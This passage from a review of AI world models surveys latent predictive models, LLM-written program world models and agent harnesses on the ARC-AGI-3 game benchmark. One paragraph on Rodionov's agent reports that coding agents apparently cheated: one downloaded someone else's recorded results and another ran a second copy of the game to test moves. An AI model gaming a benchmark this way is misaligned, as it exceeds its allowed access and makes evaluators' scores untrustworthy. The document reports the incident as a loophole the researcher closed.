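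Other work from late 2026 reports large gains in simulation. *LeWAM* raised the success rate on long tasks from 10.9% to 46.2% and on tasks that depend on contact with objects from 28.6% to 89.7%. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains the stacked levels of prediction that LeCun proposed in 2022 and plans better with them than with a single level, but nobody has yet used it to control a physical robot.

Meta's researchers have also tried making the predictor bigger. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on data from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error followed a formula:

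error = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is the computing power spent on training, E is the error that no amount of computing removes, and the experimenters fitted the other constants to the data. The formula also predicted the error of models larger than those used to fit it, and models with lower error planned more successfully. Models with at least 2 billion weights kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. This pattern fits Sutton's argument. Brooks could point out that the researchers first had to choose the right frozen encoder, since the error did not fall predictably with the V-JEPA 2 encoder.

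Success also drops when conditions change. In *Fast-JEPA*, Chen (2026) reports an average success rate of 96.5% on four standard simulated tasks but 73.8% on a set in which conditions shift during the task. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) tested latent models on a type of robot that was missing from their training. The model from Maes and colleagues had an R² of 0.62 when predicting one step ahead and 0.54 at four steps. Another model fell from 0.45 to −1.79, which is far worse than always predicting the average. The study's own model stayed above 0.9 at twenty steps.

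### What each kind of test can show

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but it can miss information stored in an unexpected form, as happened with the black and white discs. A powerful probe may also compute some of the information itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), which reads the state of a story from a language model, separates probes that use the activations for one sentence from those that combine activations for several, because the latter can do some of the tracking themselves.

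Editing a network's internal state can show that it uses the information stored there, but only for the output that the experimenter measures. In Othello-GPT, that output was the set of legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello networks to report the whole board, they often made mistakes, yet the legal moves on the mistaken board frequently matched the real ones. A network trained only to predict legal moves may keep just enough information about the board to do so. That information is still useful. After further training to say which player had more discs, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

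Craik wanted a model in order to deal with situations before they arise. Changed conditions, such as detours or a blocked drawer, test this ability most directly. But when a system fails, the fault could be in either the model or the planner.

Current evidence suggests that training a network to predict can produce a world model good enough to replace an explicit one when the training data covers the situations where the network will be used. Twenty million random Othello games provide that coverage because they include many positions no sensible player would reach, but expert games and shortest routes through Manhattan do not.

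## World models written as programs

A neural network can also write an explicit world model. An LLM reads a record of what happened in an environment and writes a program, usually in Python, which an ordinary computer then runs. As Li and colleagues point out, anyone can rerun the program and check its predictions. The method also avoids most of the labour that Cyc needed, because no person writes the rules.

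### Learning a game's rules before LLMs

Researchers had built systems that learn such rules before LLMs could write code. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes one applied to the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks. The system receives a list of objects with yes-or-no attributes. It looks for rules of the form "if certain attributes and a certain action are present now, a certain attribute or reward will follow." It adds rules one at a time, accepting only those that make no false predictions in the recorded data. To plan, it works backwards from a reward to the actions that would cause it, much as SHRDLU worked backwards from its goals.

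After training on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout, the system averaged 41 points when the paddle was moved up a few pixels. A3C, a neural network that learns a policy from rewards, averaged 11 on the same test, although it had trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game and Kansky and colleagues had given it the object information too. The rules were the same in both versions, but A3C had learned only a policy, which suited the paddle's usual position.

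Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, went further with EMPA, a program that describes a whole game in a small language designed for video games. A description specifies which types of object exist, how they move, what happens when two types touch, and how a player wins. The language can describe more than 10³⁷ games with only ten types of object. EMPA scores a description by multiplying how probable it makes the observed events by how plausible it was beforehand. It explores by planning contacts it has not yet observed, such as touching an unfamiliar object.

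Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, counting a player as more efficient for finishing more levels in fewer moves. EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 games. DDQN, a neural network that learns from rewards, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games. But EMPA's language suited the test, because the 90 games were modelled on a competition whose games are all written in that language.

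Python can express any rule that a computer can run, but there are far too many Python programs to search blindly. An LLM narrows the search because it was trained on a great deal of code and on text about doors, keys and boxes.

### Propose, replay, repair

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, set out the method that most later systems adapt:

1. Record: the agent acts at random for a few moves and stores each one as a state, an action, the next state and any reward.
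2. Propose: the LLM reads a sample of the record and writes a program that predicts the next state and the reward.
3. Replay: the computer runs the program on every recorded move and compares its predictions with what happened.
4. Repair: the LLM receives its own program together with the moves it got wrong, and rewrites it. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nothing is wrong.
5. Plan: a planning program searches for a route to the goal inside the model, and the agent follows it. Every new move joins the record, and a surprise sends the program back for repair.

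In the five-cell corridor, suppose the agent's first random moves take it back and forth between cells 2 and 3. The LLM might then write this rule:

```
if action == "right" and cell < 5:
    cell = cell + 1
```

The rule is wrong, but it reproduces every recorded move. The planner therefore proposes right, right, right. The first move works. On the second, the program predicts cell 4, but the agent stays in cell 3 because the door is shut. The LLM receives this one mismatch and corrects the rule:

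```
if action == "right" and cell < 5:
    if not (cell == 3 and door == "shut"):
        cell = cell + 1
```

The new program fits the whole record but contains no way to open the door, so the planner finds no route to cell 5. Tang and colleagues therefore impose a second condition: the program must also make the goal reachable from the start. To meet it, the LLM has to guess how doors open. It might guess that the agent picks up the key by standing in the key's cell and that "unlock" then works next to the door, though the agent has seen neither happen. The planner now finds the seven-move plan. If a guess is wrong, trying the plan produces the evidence needed to correct it.

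Tang and colleagues print the log of a similar case from MiniGrid, a set of small grid games. The agent had to pick up a box behind a locked door, and it had learned only how to turn round from its random opening moves. The LLM guessed a rule for walking forward that ignored locked doors, then corrected it after the agent walked into the door. Next the LLM assumed that the agent could collect the key by stepping onto it, but the key blocked the way. It then guessed correctly that the agent can pick things up from the neighbouring cell. Finally, the agent could not lift the box while carrying the key, so the plan had to include dropping the key first. The agent needed at most 100 actions, and it failed when Tang and colleagues removed the condition that the goal be reachable.

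They also proved a limit on how long this can take. Let D be the largest number of moves needed to get from any state to any other, and let K be the largest number of surprises that are independent, meaning that none of them follows from the rest. With a perfect planner, each plan either reaches the goal or meets a new surprise within D moves, so the agent needs at most

D × (K + 1)

actions. If D is 20 and K is 5, that is 120. The proof assumes that the LLM always finds a program that meets both conditions, which is the hard part in practice.

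WorldCoder's best-known test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. WorldCoder wrote a working model of the game from 50 actions, and the same program handled levels with more boxes. The LLM's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Sokoban, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. But an LLM that chose each move itself solved only about 15% of the basic levels, so prior knowledge of the game was not enough to play it well. Tang and colleagues also added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, a rule the standard game lacks, and WorldCoder learned that rule too.

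A program can pass every replay and still be a poor basis for choosing moves. In Connect Four, if no recorded game ended with a diagonal line of four, a program without the diagonal rule would replay the record perfectly and then lose to a diagonal. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) is named for this risk, but it reports that LLM-written models of Connect Four, refined until they predicted every tested move correctly and paired with a search program, beat the same LLM playing directly by 29 games to 1. Replaying moves that the LLM has not seen reduces the risk. *Mind-Studio* (2026), which writes models of games where the player sees only part of the state, tests each program on withheld moves and returns up to 20 mismatches for a local fix, for at most three rounds.

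*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) named such programs "Code World Models". It appeared soon after the first version of WorldCoder. The name has also been used for two other kinds of system. Meta's Code World Model is an LLM trained on records of Python programs running. In *Code World Model* (2026), a program keeps the state of a virtual world and a neural network renders it as video.

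### From one program to hundreds

WorldCoder puts everything it knows into one program. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, this produced fewer than 100 lines of code, which let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that the game does not have. *PoE-World*, by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij, Kevin Ellis and others, replaces the single program with hundreds of small ones. Each covers one cause and effect, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system turns each small program into a set of probabilities. The value that the program predicts gets most of the probability, other values get a little, and anything the program does not mention gets equal probabilities throughout. A formula then combines them:

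P(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ × p₂(next state)^θ₂ × p₃(next state)^θ₃ × …

Here p₁ is the probability the first program gives to a next state, θ₁ is that program's weight, and ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the player presses left while standing against a wall, and its horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or +2. Program A is "pressing left on a platform gives a speed of −2" and has weight 1. Program B is "touching a wall gives a speed of 0" and has weight 2.

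| Next speed | Program A | Program B | A¹ × B² | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00225 | 5.2% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0405 | 94.5% |
| +2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.000125 | 0.3% |

The model predicts that the player stops. With equal weights, speeds of −2 and 0 would tie at about 49% each. The skull program gives every speed the same probability, so it doesn't affect this prediction.

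Optimisers closely related to gradient descent adjust the weights to make the recorded frames as probable as possible. This partly answers LeCun's objection about gradients, since an optimiser can adjust a program's weight even though it can't adjust the code. The system then deletes programs whose weights fall below 0.01, which removes many of the LLM's bad guesses without any rewriting.

The world model for Montezuma's Revenge was more than 4,000 lines long. A player needs at least 100 actions to reach the game's first reward, a key. With eight possible actions at each step, there are too many sequences to search them all. The planner therefore first searches for a sequence of contacts between objects, such as reaching a ladder and then a rope. If a step fails in the real game, the system updates the model and looks for another path.

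PoE-World was the only system in the comparison to collect the key, both in the original game and in a rearranged version, but it succeeded in only five of nine attempts in the original and four of nine in the rearranged version. Without extra rules that exclude impossible scenes, such as a player hanging beside a rope instead of on it, it succeeded in only two of nine attempts in each version. Next-frame prediction accuracy was almost the same with the extra rules (31%) as without them (30%), so a small change in that score can accompany a large change in how useful a model is for planning.

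Weighted programs can also handle chance. If a creature moves left once and right another time from the same state, no deterministic program can match both records, so none will pass a strict replay test. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a version of Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft. Its system, OneLife, has an LLM explore the game for a single episode with no goal or reward. OneLife then writes laws, each with a precondition that determines when the law applies and an effect. One law has zombies step towards a nearby player. Of two laws for skeletons, one keeps them still and the other moves them at random, and the weights blend the two. During fitting, a recorded move changes the weights only of the laws that predicted something about it.

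Khan and colleagues tested whether models would rank the true next state above several impossible ones, such as a state in which the player has crafted a tool without the materials. Each test had 7 to 11 candidates. OneLife did best, but it put the true state first in only 18.7% of cases. The same laws with weights fitted by PoE-World's method did so in 10.8%, random ranking in 8.5%, and WorldCoder, which assumes a deterministic world, in 0%.

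The model did better at comparing plans. In three tests, it had to predict which of two plans would earn more, such as fighting two zombies at once or first gathering wood to make a sword. It chose correctly each time, but random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. It also underestimated the value of the sword, predicting scores of 2.03 and 1.67 where the game gave 2.0 and 1.0.

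### Rules that overrule a language model

Some worlds consist of text, and no short program could write the next page of an online shop. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, keep the LLM as the predictor and use Python rules to correct it. The LLM gives each candidate next state a probability p. Each rule scores the candidate, normally between −1 (it breaks the rule) and 1, or 0 if the rule does not apply. E is the sum of these scores multiplied by their weights, and the system picks the candidate with the highest value of

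p × exp(γE)

The number γ is 1 plus the gap between the largest and smallest values of log p, so a single rule of weight 1 that scores the LLM's favourite candidate at −1 can always overturn the LLM's preference. For example, if the LLM gives one candidate 0.8 and another 0.2, γ is 1 + ln(0.8/0.2), or about 2.39. The rule then cuts the favourite's score from 0.8 to about 0.07, below the other candidate's 0.2.

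The rules come from the LLM's mistakes. The system groups similar errors, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, writes a Python function to fix each group. The system keeps a function only if it improves accuracy on a set of development questions. Zhao and colleagues then train the LLM further, mostly on the examples that the rules do not cover, and repeat the process with the mistakes that remain. They tested two small LLMs on multiple-choice questions about the next state in elementary science tasks (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and Minecraft crafting (PlanCraft):

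| Test and LLM | LLM trained on all the data | LLM trained on part of it | Rules alone | LLM and rules together | Share of data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, Llama 1B | 64.4% | 61.7% | 54.7% | 68.3% | 45% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen 4B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 58.4% | 71.0% | 45% |
| WebShop, Llama 1B | 47.5% | 45.9% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 60% |
| WebShop, Qwen 4B | 47.3% | 46.1% | 90.8% | 92.6% | 60% |
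| PlanCraft, Llama 1B | 80.5% | 75.4% | 81.2% | 87.7% | 35% |
| PlanCraft, Qwen 4B | 90.1% | 85.1% | 77.0% | 88.4% | 35% |

The combination beat full training in five of the six cases, using about half the data. Combining them helps most clearly in ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, where neither part does as well alone. In WebShop, the rules account for nearly all of the performance. The two LLMs have only one and four billion weights, so these results don't show how much a frontier model would gain.

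Zhao and colleagues also compared their method with WALL-E, which puts rules into the LLM's prompt as text. On WebShop, the trained Llama model scored 46.1% with WALL-E and 92.2% when Python applied the rules. The older models given the Tower of Hanoi method in their prompts had a similar problem.

### How much experience each method needs

The strongest argument for writing world models as programs is how little experience they require:

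| Task | Program-writing system | Neural network trained on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, two boxes | WorldCoder: 50 actions | over 1 million steps |
| MiniGrid, box behind a locked door | WorldCoder: at most 100 actions | PPO: failed after 300 million |
| Montezuma's Revenge, first key | PoE-World: under 1,000 demonstration frames and at most 3,000 steps of its own | PPO: failed after 20 million |
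| Pong | PoE-World: lost by 12 points after the same amount of experience | PPO: lost by 21 after 100,000 steps, won by 17 after 20 million |

PPO is a widely used method that trains a policy by trial and reward. It is a weak baseline for Montezuma's Revenge, since Go-Explore, a method designed for games with rare rewards, had got far beyond the first key by 2021, though with vastly more play. The networks in the table also start with random weights, while the LLM that writes the programs has already trained on much of what people have written about games. Tsividis and colleagues note of their own comparison that such networks are not meant to capture the background knowledge people bring to a new game. Brooks would include the LLM's training in the cost. A fair reply is that a company pays for that training once, and the same LLM can then write models of many games.

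The Pong result favours Sutton. PoE-World built a rough model of the game from a few minutes of play, but a network with unlimited practice became far better at playing it. The two approaches can also work in sequence. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues let a PPO network practise inside the written model first, it overtook a random player after 200,000 steps in the real game, while a network without that practice needed a million.

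### Objects, physics and cost

Most of these systems are given a list of objects. *PoE-World* gets its list from software that reads Atari games' memory. The software was unreliable, so the team corrected it by hand for the two games and judged that doing this for the whole Atari collection was not feasible. They also wrote the function that decides whether two objects are touching. Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter so that it would expose its full state. A neural detector could supply the list from a camera, as it does for the concept learner, but its mistakes would enter the record the LLM works from. If the detector missed the key in one frame, the LLM might write a rule to explain why keys vanish.

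Real-world movement is also difficult to model. Objects in Atari games move a whole number of pixels per frame, so an LLM can read their speed straight from the record, but when a robot pushes a box, the result depends on friction, weight and the exact point of contact. In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), the LLM writes the form of the physical rules, and a fitting procedure sets constants in them from recorded motion. Before the system sees the task, the LLM writes general code for contact between objects and repairs it until it passes tests, such as checks that objects don't pass through one another and that a pushed box turns the right way. Even when the rules have the right form, a small error in a constant grows over a long prediction, as errors do in a latent model.

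Writing the programs is fairly cheap. WorldCoder used about $15 worth of GPT-4 for Sokoban and then needed no more LLM calls, however many moves it made. All the board-game experiments in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* cost about $2. PoE-World had a budget of $20 per run and took about eight hours. However, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting can still be expensive. Planning can take more computing than writing. Most of PoE-World's planning runs, for a game that people play in real time, finished within 24 hours, but parts of them used up to 100 processors at once.

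## ARC-AGI-3 and the need for an explicit model

PoE-World started with a list of the objects on the screen, and the LLM behind WorldCoder had almost certainly been trained on text about Sokoban. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of newly invented games that removes both advantages. An agent gets no object list, instructions or stated goal, so it has to work out how each game behaves. Researchers have run the same LLMs on these games with and without an explicit world model, and these comparisons are the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether an AI system needs one.

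### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format of the games. On each turn the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and chooses from at most seven actions: five key presses, an undo, and selecting a cell. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things. If the corridor were one of these games, the key would be a plain coloured shape, and the agent would not know that its goal was to reach cell 5.

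The score for a level compares the agent with people playing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Using fewer actions than people earns only a small bonus. Each level is weighted by its number, so an agent that finishes only the first three of six levels can score at most 6/21, or 29%. Only moves in the real game count as actions, not thinking or running code, which favours an agent with a good model to plan in.

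Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human figure for a level is roughly the median among those who finished it. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The foundation published 25 of the 135 games. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 secret for a contest. The public games are easier than the others.

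At launch, the best frontier model on the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two newer models did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs to find out why. The most common failure was identifying what an action did without turning this into a usable rule. In a game called cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that turning the container and then dipping it would copy the pattern on display. Models also mistook the games for Tetris, Breakout or Sokoban. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves with a wrong theory of what clicking did, which then ruined its attempt at the second level.

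These look like the failures that Marcus would predict, but the low scores also reflected how ARC Prize ran the test. The models had no tools, and each could pass only its own written reply from one move to the next. Others ran the same models in a better harness, the ordinary software that feeds a model its inputs, keeps its memory and runs its tools. On launch day, the company Symbolica reported in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games with Symbolica's harness, compared with 0.25% without it.

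ARC Prize keeps such results off its official leaderboard because the people who build a harness may put their own knowledge of the games into it. To show how easily this can happen, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### Rodionov's agent

Sergey Rodionov of SingularityNET, an AI company, built a harness around an explicit world model. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a version from May that uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read, edit and run files. Codex starts with three nearly empty Python files and has to fill them with code that predicts the next state, code that converts between the picture and the state, and a planner.

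From there the agent works much as WorldCoder does. The main addition is that it must keep simplifying its program by replacing special cases with general rules. The idea is that a shorter program is more likely to hold on the next level. In the corridor, "the agent cannot enter cell 4 while the door is shut" and "a shut door blocks whatever tries to pass it" both fit everything the agent has seen, but only the second still works when the next level puts the door somewhere else.

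The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and 41.29% with the older GPT-5.4. Results varied widely between games. GPT-5.5 made 1,586 moves in one game without finishing the first level, and it scored 57.80% on another where GPT-5.4 had scored 100%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong program too early and keeps refining it.

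He also had to stop his agents from cheating. In an early test, one agent appears to have learned the name of its game and downloaded someone else's recorded results. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game and tried out moves there, which gave it a perfect world model without having to build one. Rodionov closed these loopholes, hid the benchmark's name and threw out the affected results.

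### Removing the parts one at a time

The May paper could not show which parts of the design mattered. In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of the agent on the public games:

- The text-only agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The program agent must also maintain a Python model and a planner, in whatever form it likes.
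- The simplifying agent also receives repeated instructions to simplify its program.
- The verifying agent also gets ready-made templates and tools for exact replay, and must reproduce every cell of every recorded picture.

He ran each version with two models and two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it acts.

| Model and effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and verified |
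|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Every version improved with the better model and with more effort. The text-only agent scored 38 points higher in the strongest setting than in the weakest, while the largest gap between versions in any one setting was about 14 points. One would expect this from Sutton's Bitter Lesson.

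Requiring the agent to maintain a program did not help by itself, and it lowered the score in three of the four settings. Simplifying the program raised the score in every setting but the weakest. The verifying agent scored highest in every setting, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text-only agent. It also received templates and tools that the others lacked, so Rodionov does not attribute its lead to the replay check alone.

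Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, because he ran each combination only once per game. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verifying agent scored 4.76% on one game where the simplifying agent got a perfect score. A perfect score there would have raised the verifying agent's average by almost four points, more than its lead over the text-only agent in that setting.

Rodionov then tried a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with slightly improved versions of the text-only and verifying agents:

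| Agent and effort | Score | Levels finished (of 183) | Actions | Tokens (weighted by price, millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, extra high | 92.3% | 178 | not given | 32 |
| Verified program, extra high | 99.0% | 183 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Text only, maximum | 96.0% | 183 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verified program, maximum | 98.8% | 183 | 7,758 | 103 |

The human action counts for all 183 levels total 17,135. At maximum effort, an agent that kept only a written description finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than people need. Rodionov concluded that the extra machinery was unnecessary in that setting, though it still gave a higher score.

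The "text only" agent could still write and run Python, but it didn't have to keep a working model of the game. The experiment therefore tests the value of maintaining a program and gives little evidence about how a network would do without any code. Rodionov also warns that he tested only the public games. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after those games came out, so the model may have seen them in its training data and could have recognised one from the picture even with its name removed.

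### A second attempt at the same question

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, reached a more favourable verdict on programs. Their harness also has the LLM write a program, replay the history through it, search for plans inside it and check each move against its prediction. With Claude Fable 5 it scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding agent. They then removed one part at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions:

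| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Prose in place of the program | 58.8% |
| No check during each plan | 52.4% |

Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points. In one level, the agent has to fit pieces together by their connectors. With the program, it listed the possible arrangements and finished in 279 actions, while the prose version kept going back over the connection rules and took 1,219.

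In both studies, a program helped when the agent kept comparing it with the real game, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The version of Schema that had a program but carried out its plans without checking them did worse than the prose version. Rodionov's plain program agent also usually did worse than his text-only agent.

Some of Schema's lead over standard coding agents may also have little to do with programs. Zeng and colleagues report 62.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort in Codex, while Rodionov's text-only agent scored 96.0% with the same model, effort and coding agent. Rodionov prompted his agent to keep a written account of the game and analyse each failed attempt. The two setups differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that requiring an agent to keep and revise a model of the game matters more than whether the model is in Python.

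Programs may have a clearer advantage over longer periods. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, Schema's program had 2,012 lines after about 20,000 actions, while a version that kept prose notes had 6,133 lines of them. The program's rule for sliding on ice, learned early in the run, still worked in a new room about 25,000 actions later, after the harness had condensed the model's working memory at least 20 times.

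Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, on 21 text games with hidden rules. At medium effort Astra solved 19 with Schema and 11 without. At maximum effort it solved 21 with Schema and 19 without. As in Rodionov's study, the explicit program helped less when the model already did well without it.

### GPT-6 Astra's notes

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's tests of Astra on the semi-private games, using two harnesses. These games are not public, which largely avoids Rodionov's worry about training data. In the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

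| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol finished all six levels of cd82, the paint game, once it could keep its reasoning. On the official leaderboard, no frontier model had got past the first level.

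In the bottom row of Astra's results, reasoning is turned off, so there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, yet the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. Much of the gain may come from a fuller memory of what happened in the game.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, without being required to write a program. ARC Prize does not regard this as general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules, involve no chance and always have a definite goal.

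Many of the notes that Astra wrote in the standard harness were in a compact shorthand of its own, which is relevant to the dispute over symbols. "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and the direction it faces. "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for moving two mechanisms, which Astra named by their colour numbers. Another note listed the coordinates to click for each control.

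ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness with a sandbox, a closed-off computer where it could run code. Astra wrote a different set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against the game.

### Invented symbols or necessary symbols?

Connectionists can claim these results as a success. Astra came up with its own list of objects, notation and format for rules while playing, using abilities it had gained in training. This is roughly what LeCun and Browning meant when they argued that machines could learn to manipulate symbols without people building in that ability. The lightest harnesses have also done well in ARC Prize's contest. Tufa Labs, which led in June, had a small open model write Python as it played. According to ARC Prize, the team found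 that hand-made tools made the model perform worse.

Someone on the symbolic side would point to Astra's notes, which keep a separate record of each object, give values to variables and state what each action does, much as Marcus had asked. "P=(24,20)" also fits Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol, since it stands for the player's position and Astra's next moves depend on it. Once Astra had a sandbox, it chose to write solvers and run them on an ordinary computer.

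Both descriptions are accurate, so the disagreement is over whether Astra needed the symbols. ARC Prize's results can't settle that. In the standard harness, Astra had to write notes because it had no other memory. The notes show what kind of text it tends to write, but nobody tested how well it would do with notes in ordinary prose. Its best scores came when visible notes were not its only memory, which counts against the idea that it needs an explicit model outside the network. But its hidden reasoning may use the same shorthand, and ARC Prize cannot read it.

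The notes are readable, but unlike SHRDLU's database or Rodionov's programs, they are not run by a computer. The network reads the rule and applies it itself, so it can make mistakes. This was probably enough because ARC-AGI-3 levels are short, averaging about 94 human actions each. In tests that required thousands of exact steps, GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost every time until it could run code.

The results refute the claim that people have to build an explicit world model into an AI system before it can master an unfamiliar game. They don't rule out the weaker claim that such a model makes agents cheaper or more reliable, and the evidence for that claim is better for weaker LLMs and longer tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that runs an open model on a single graphics card. The agent stores confirmed rules, rejected guesses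 and reusable scripts in files, and it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any one component.

Newer frontier models have pushed both kinds of score up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the foundation's results of 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
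| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

### AlexNot

AlexNot, by contrast, has no neural network. Nicky Case and Nora Danger built it for ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two tasks share a rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance.

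AlexNot searches for a short, human-readable program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It starts with many candidate programs, keeps the ones that best balance accuracy and length, varies them and repeats. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search towards promising changes, such as moving or counting shapes.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks for $0.000035 each, or less than a cent for 240 tasks. Case and Danger write that this is comparable to the top three entries in the 2025 contest, at less than one five-thousandth of the price. But those entries were tested on hidden tasks, not public ones that anyone can study. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural network that won in 2025 with 24%, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This suggests that AlexNot solves some tasks that the network misses, though the two scores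 may come from different sets of hidden tasks.

Systems that learn did far better in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and Frieder's system, in which an LLM writes and tests a program for each task, reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Even a network trained from scratch with 76 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, scored 35.69%. AlexNot is good evidence that a program without any learning can solve some problems it has never seen, and do so very cheaply, but not that symbols alone can compete. Case and Danger say they don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI, and they only sketch how AlexNot might be extended to ARC-AGI-3.

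## Search and proof checking alongside networks

Researchers have spent ten years improving the networks inside hybrid systems for games and mathematics, so we can see which symbolic parts they kept and which they dropped. A symbolic part can find answers, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. It can also supply training signals by determining whether a network's attempt succeeded, or only verify an answer that a network or a person has produced. As networks improved, they took over much of the work of finding answers, more so in mathematics than in board games, but almost none of the work of verifying them.

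### From AlphaGo to MuZero

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain how it worked in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A policy network gave each move a probability, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through games against itself. An ordinary program applied the rules of Go and ran a tree search that called the networks. Kautz used this arrangement as the example for the second of his six types.

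The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move it keeps three numbers: P, the probability from the policy network; N, how often the search has tried the move; and Q, the average evaluation of the positions it led to. On each pass the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total tries) / (1 + N)

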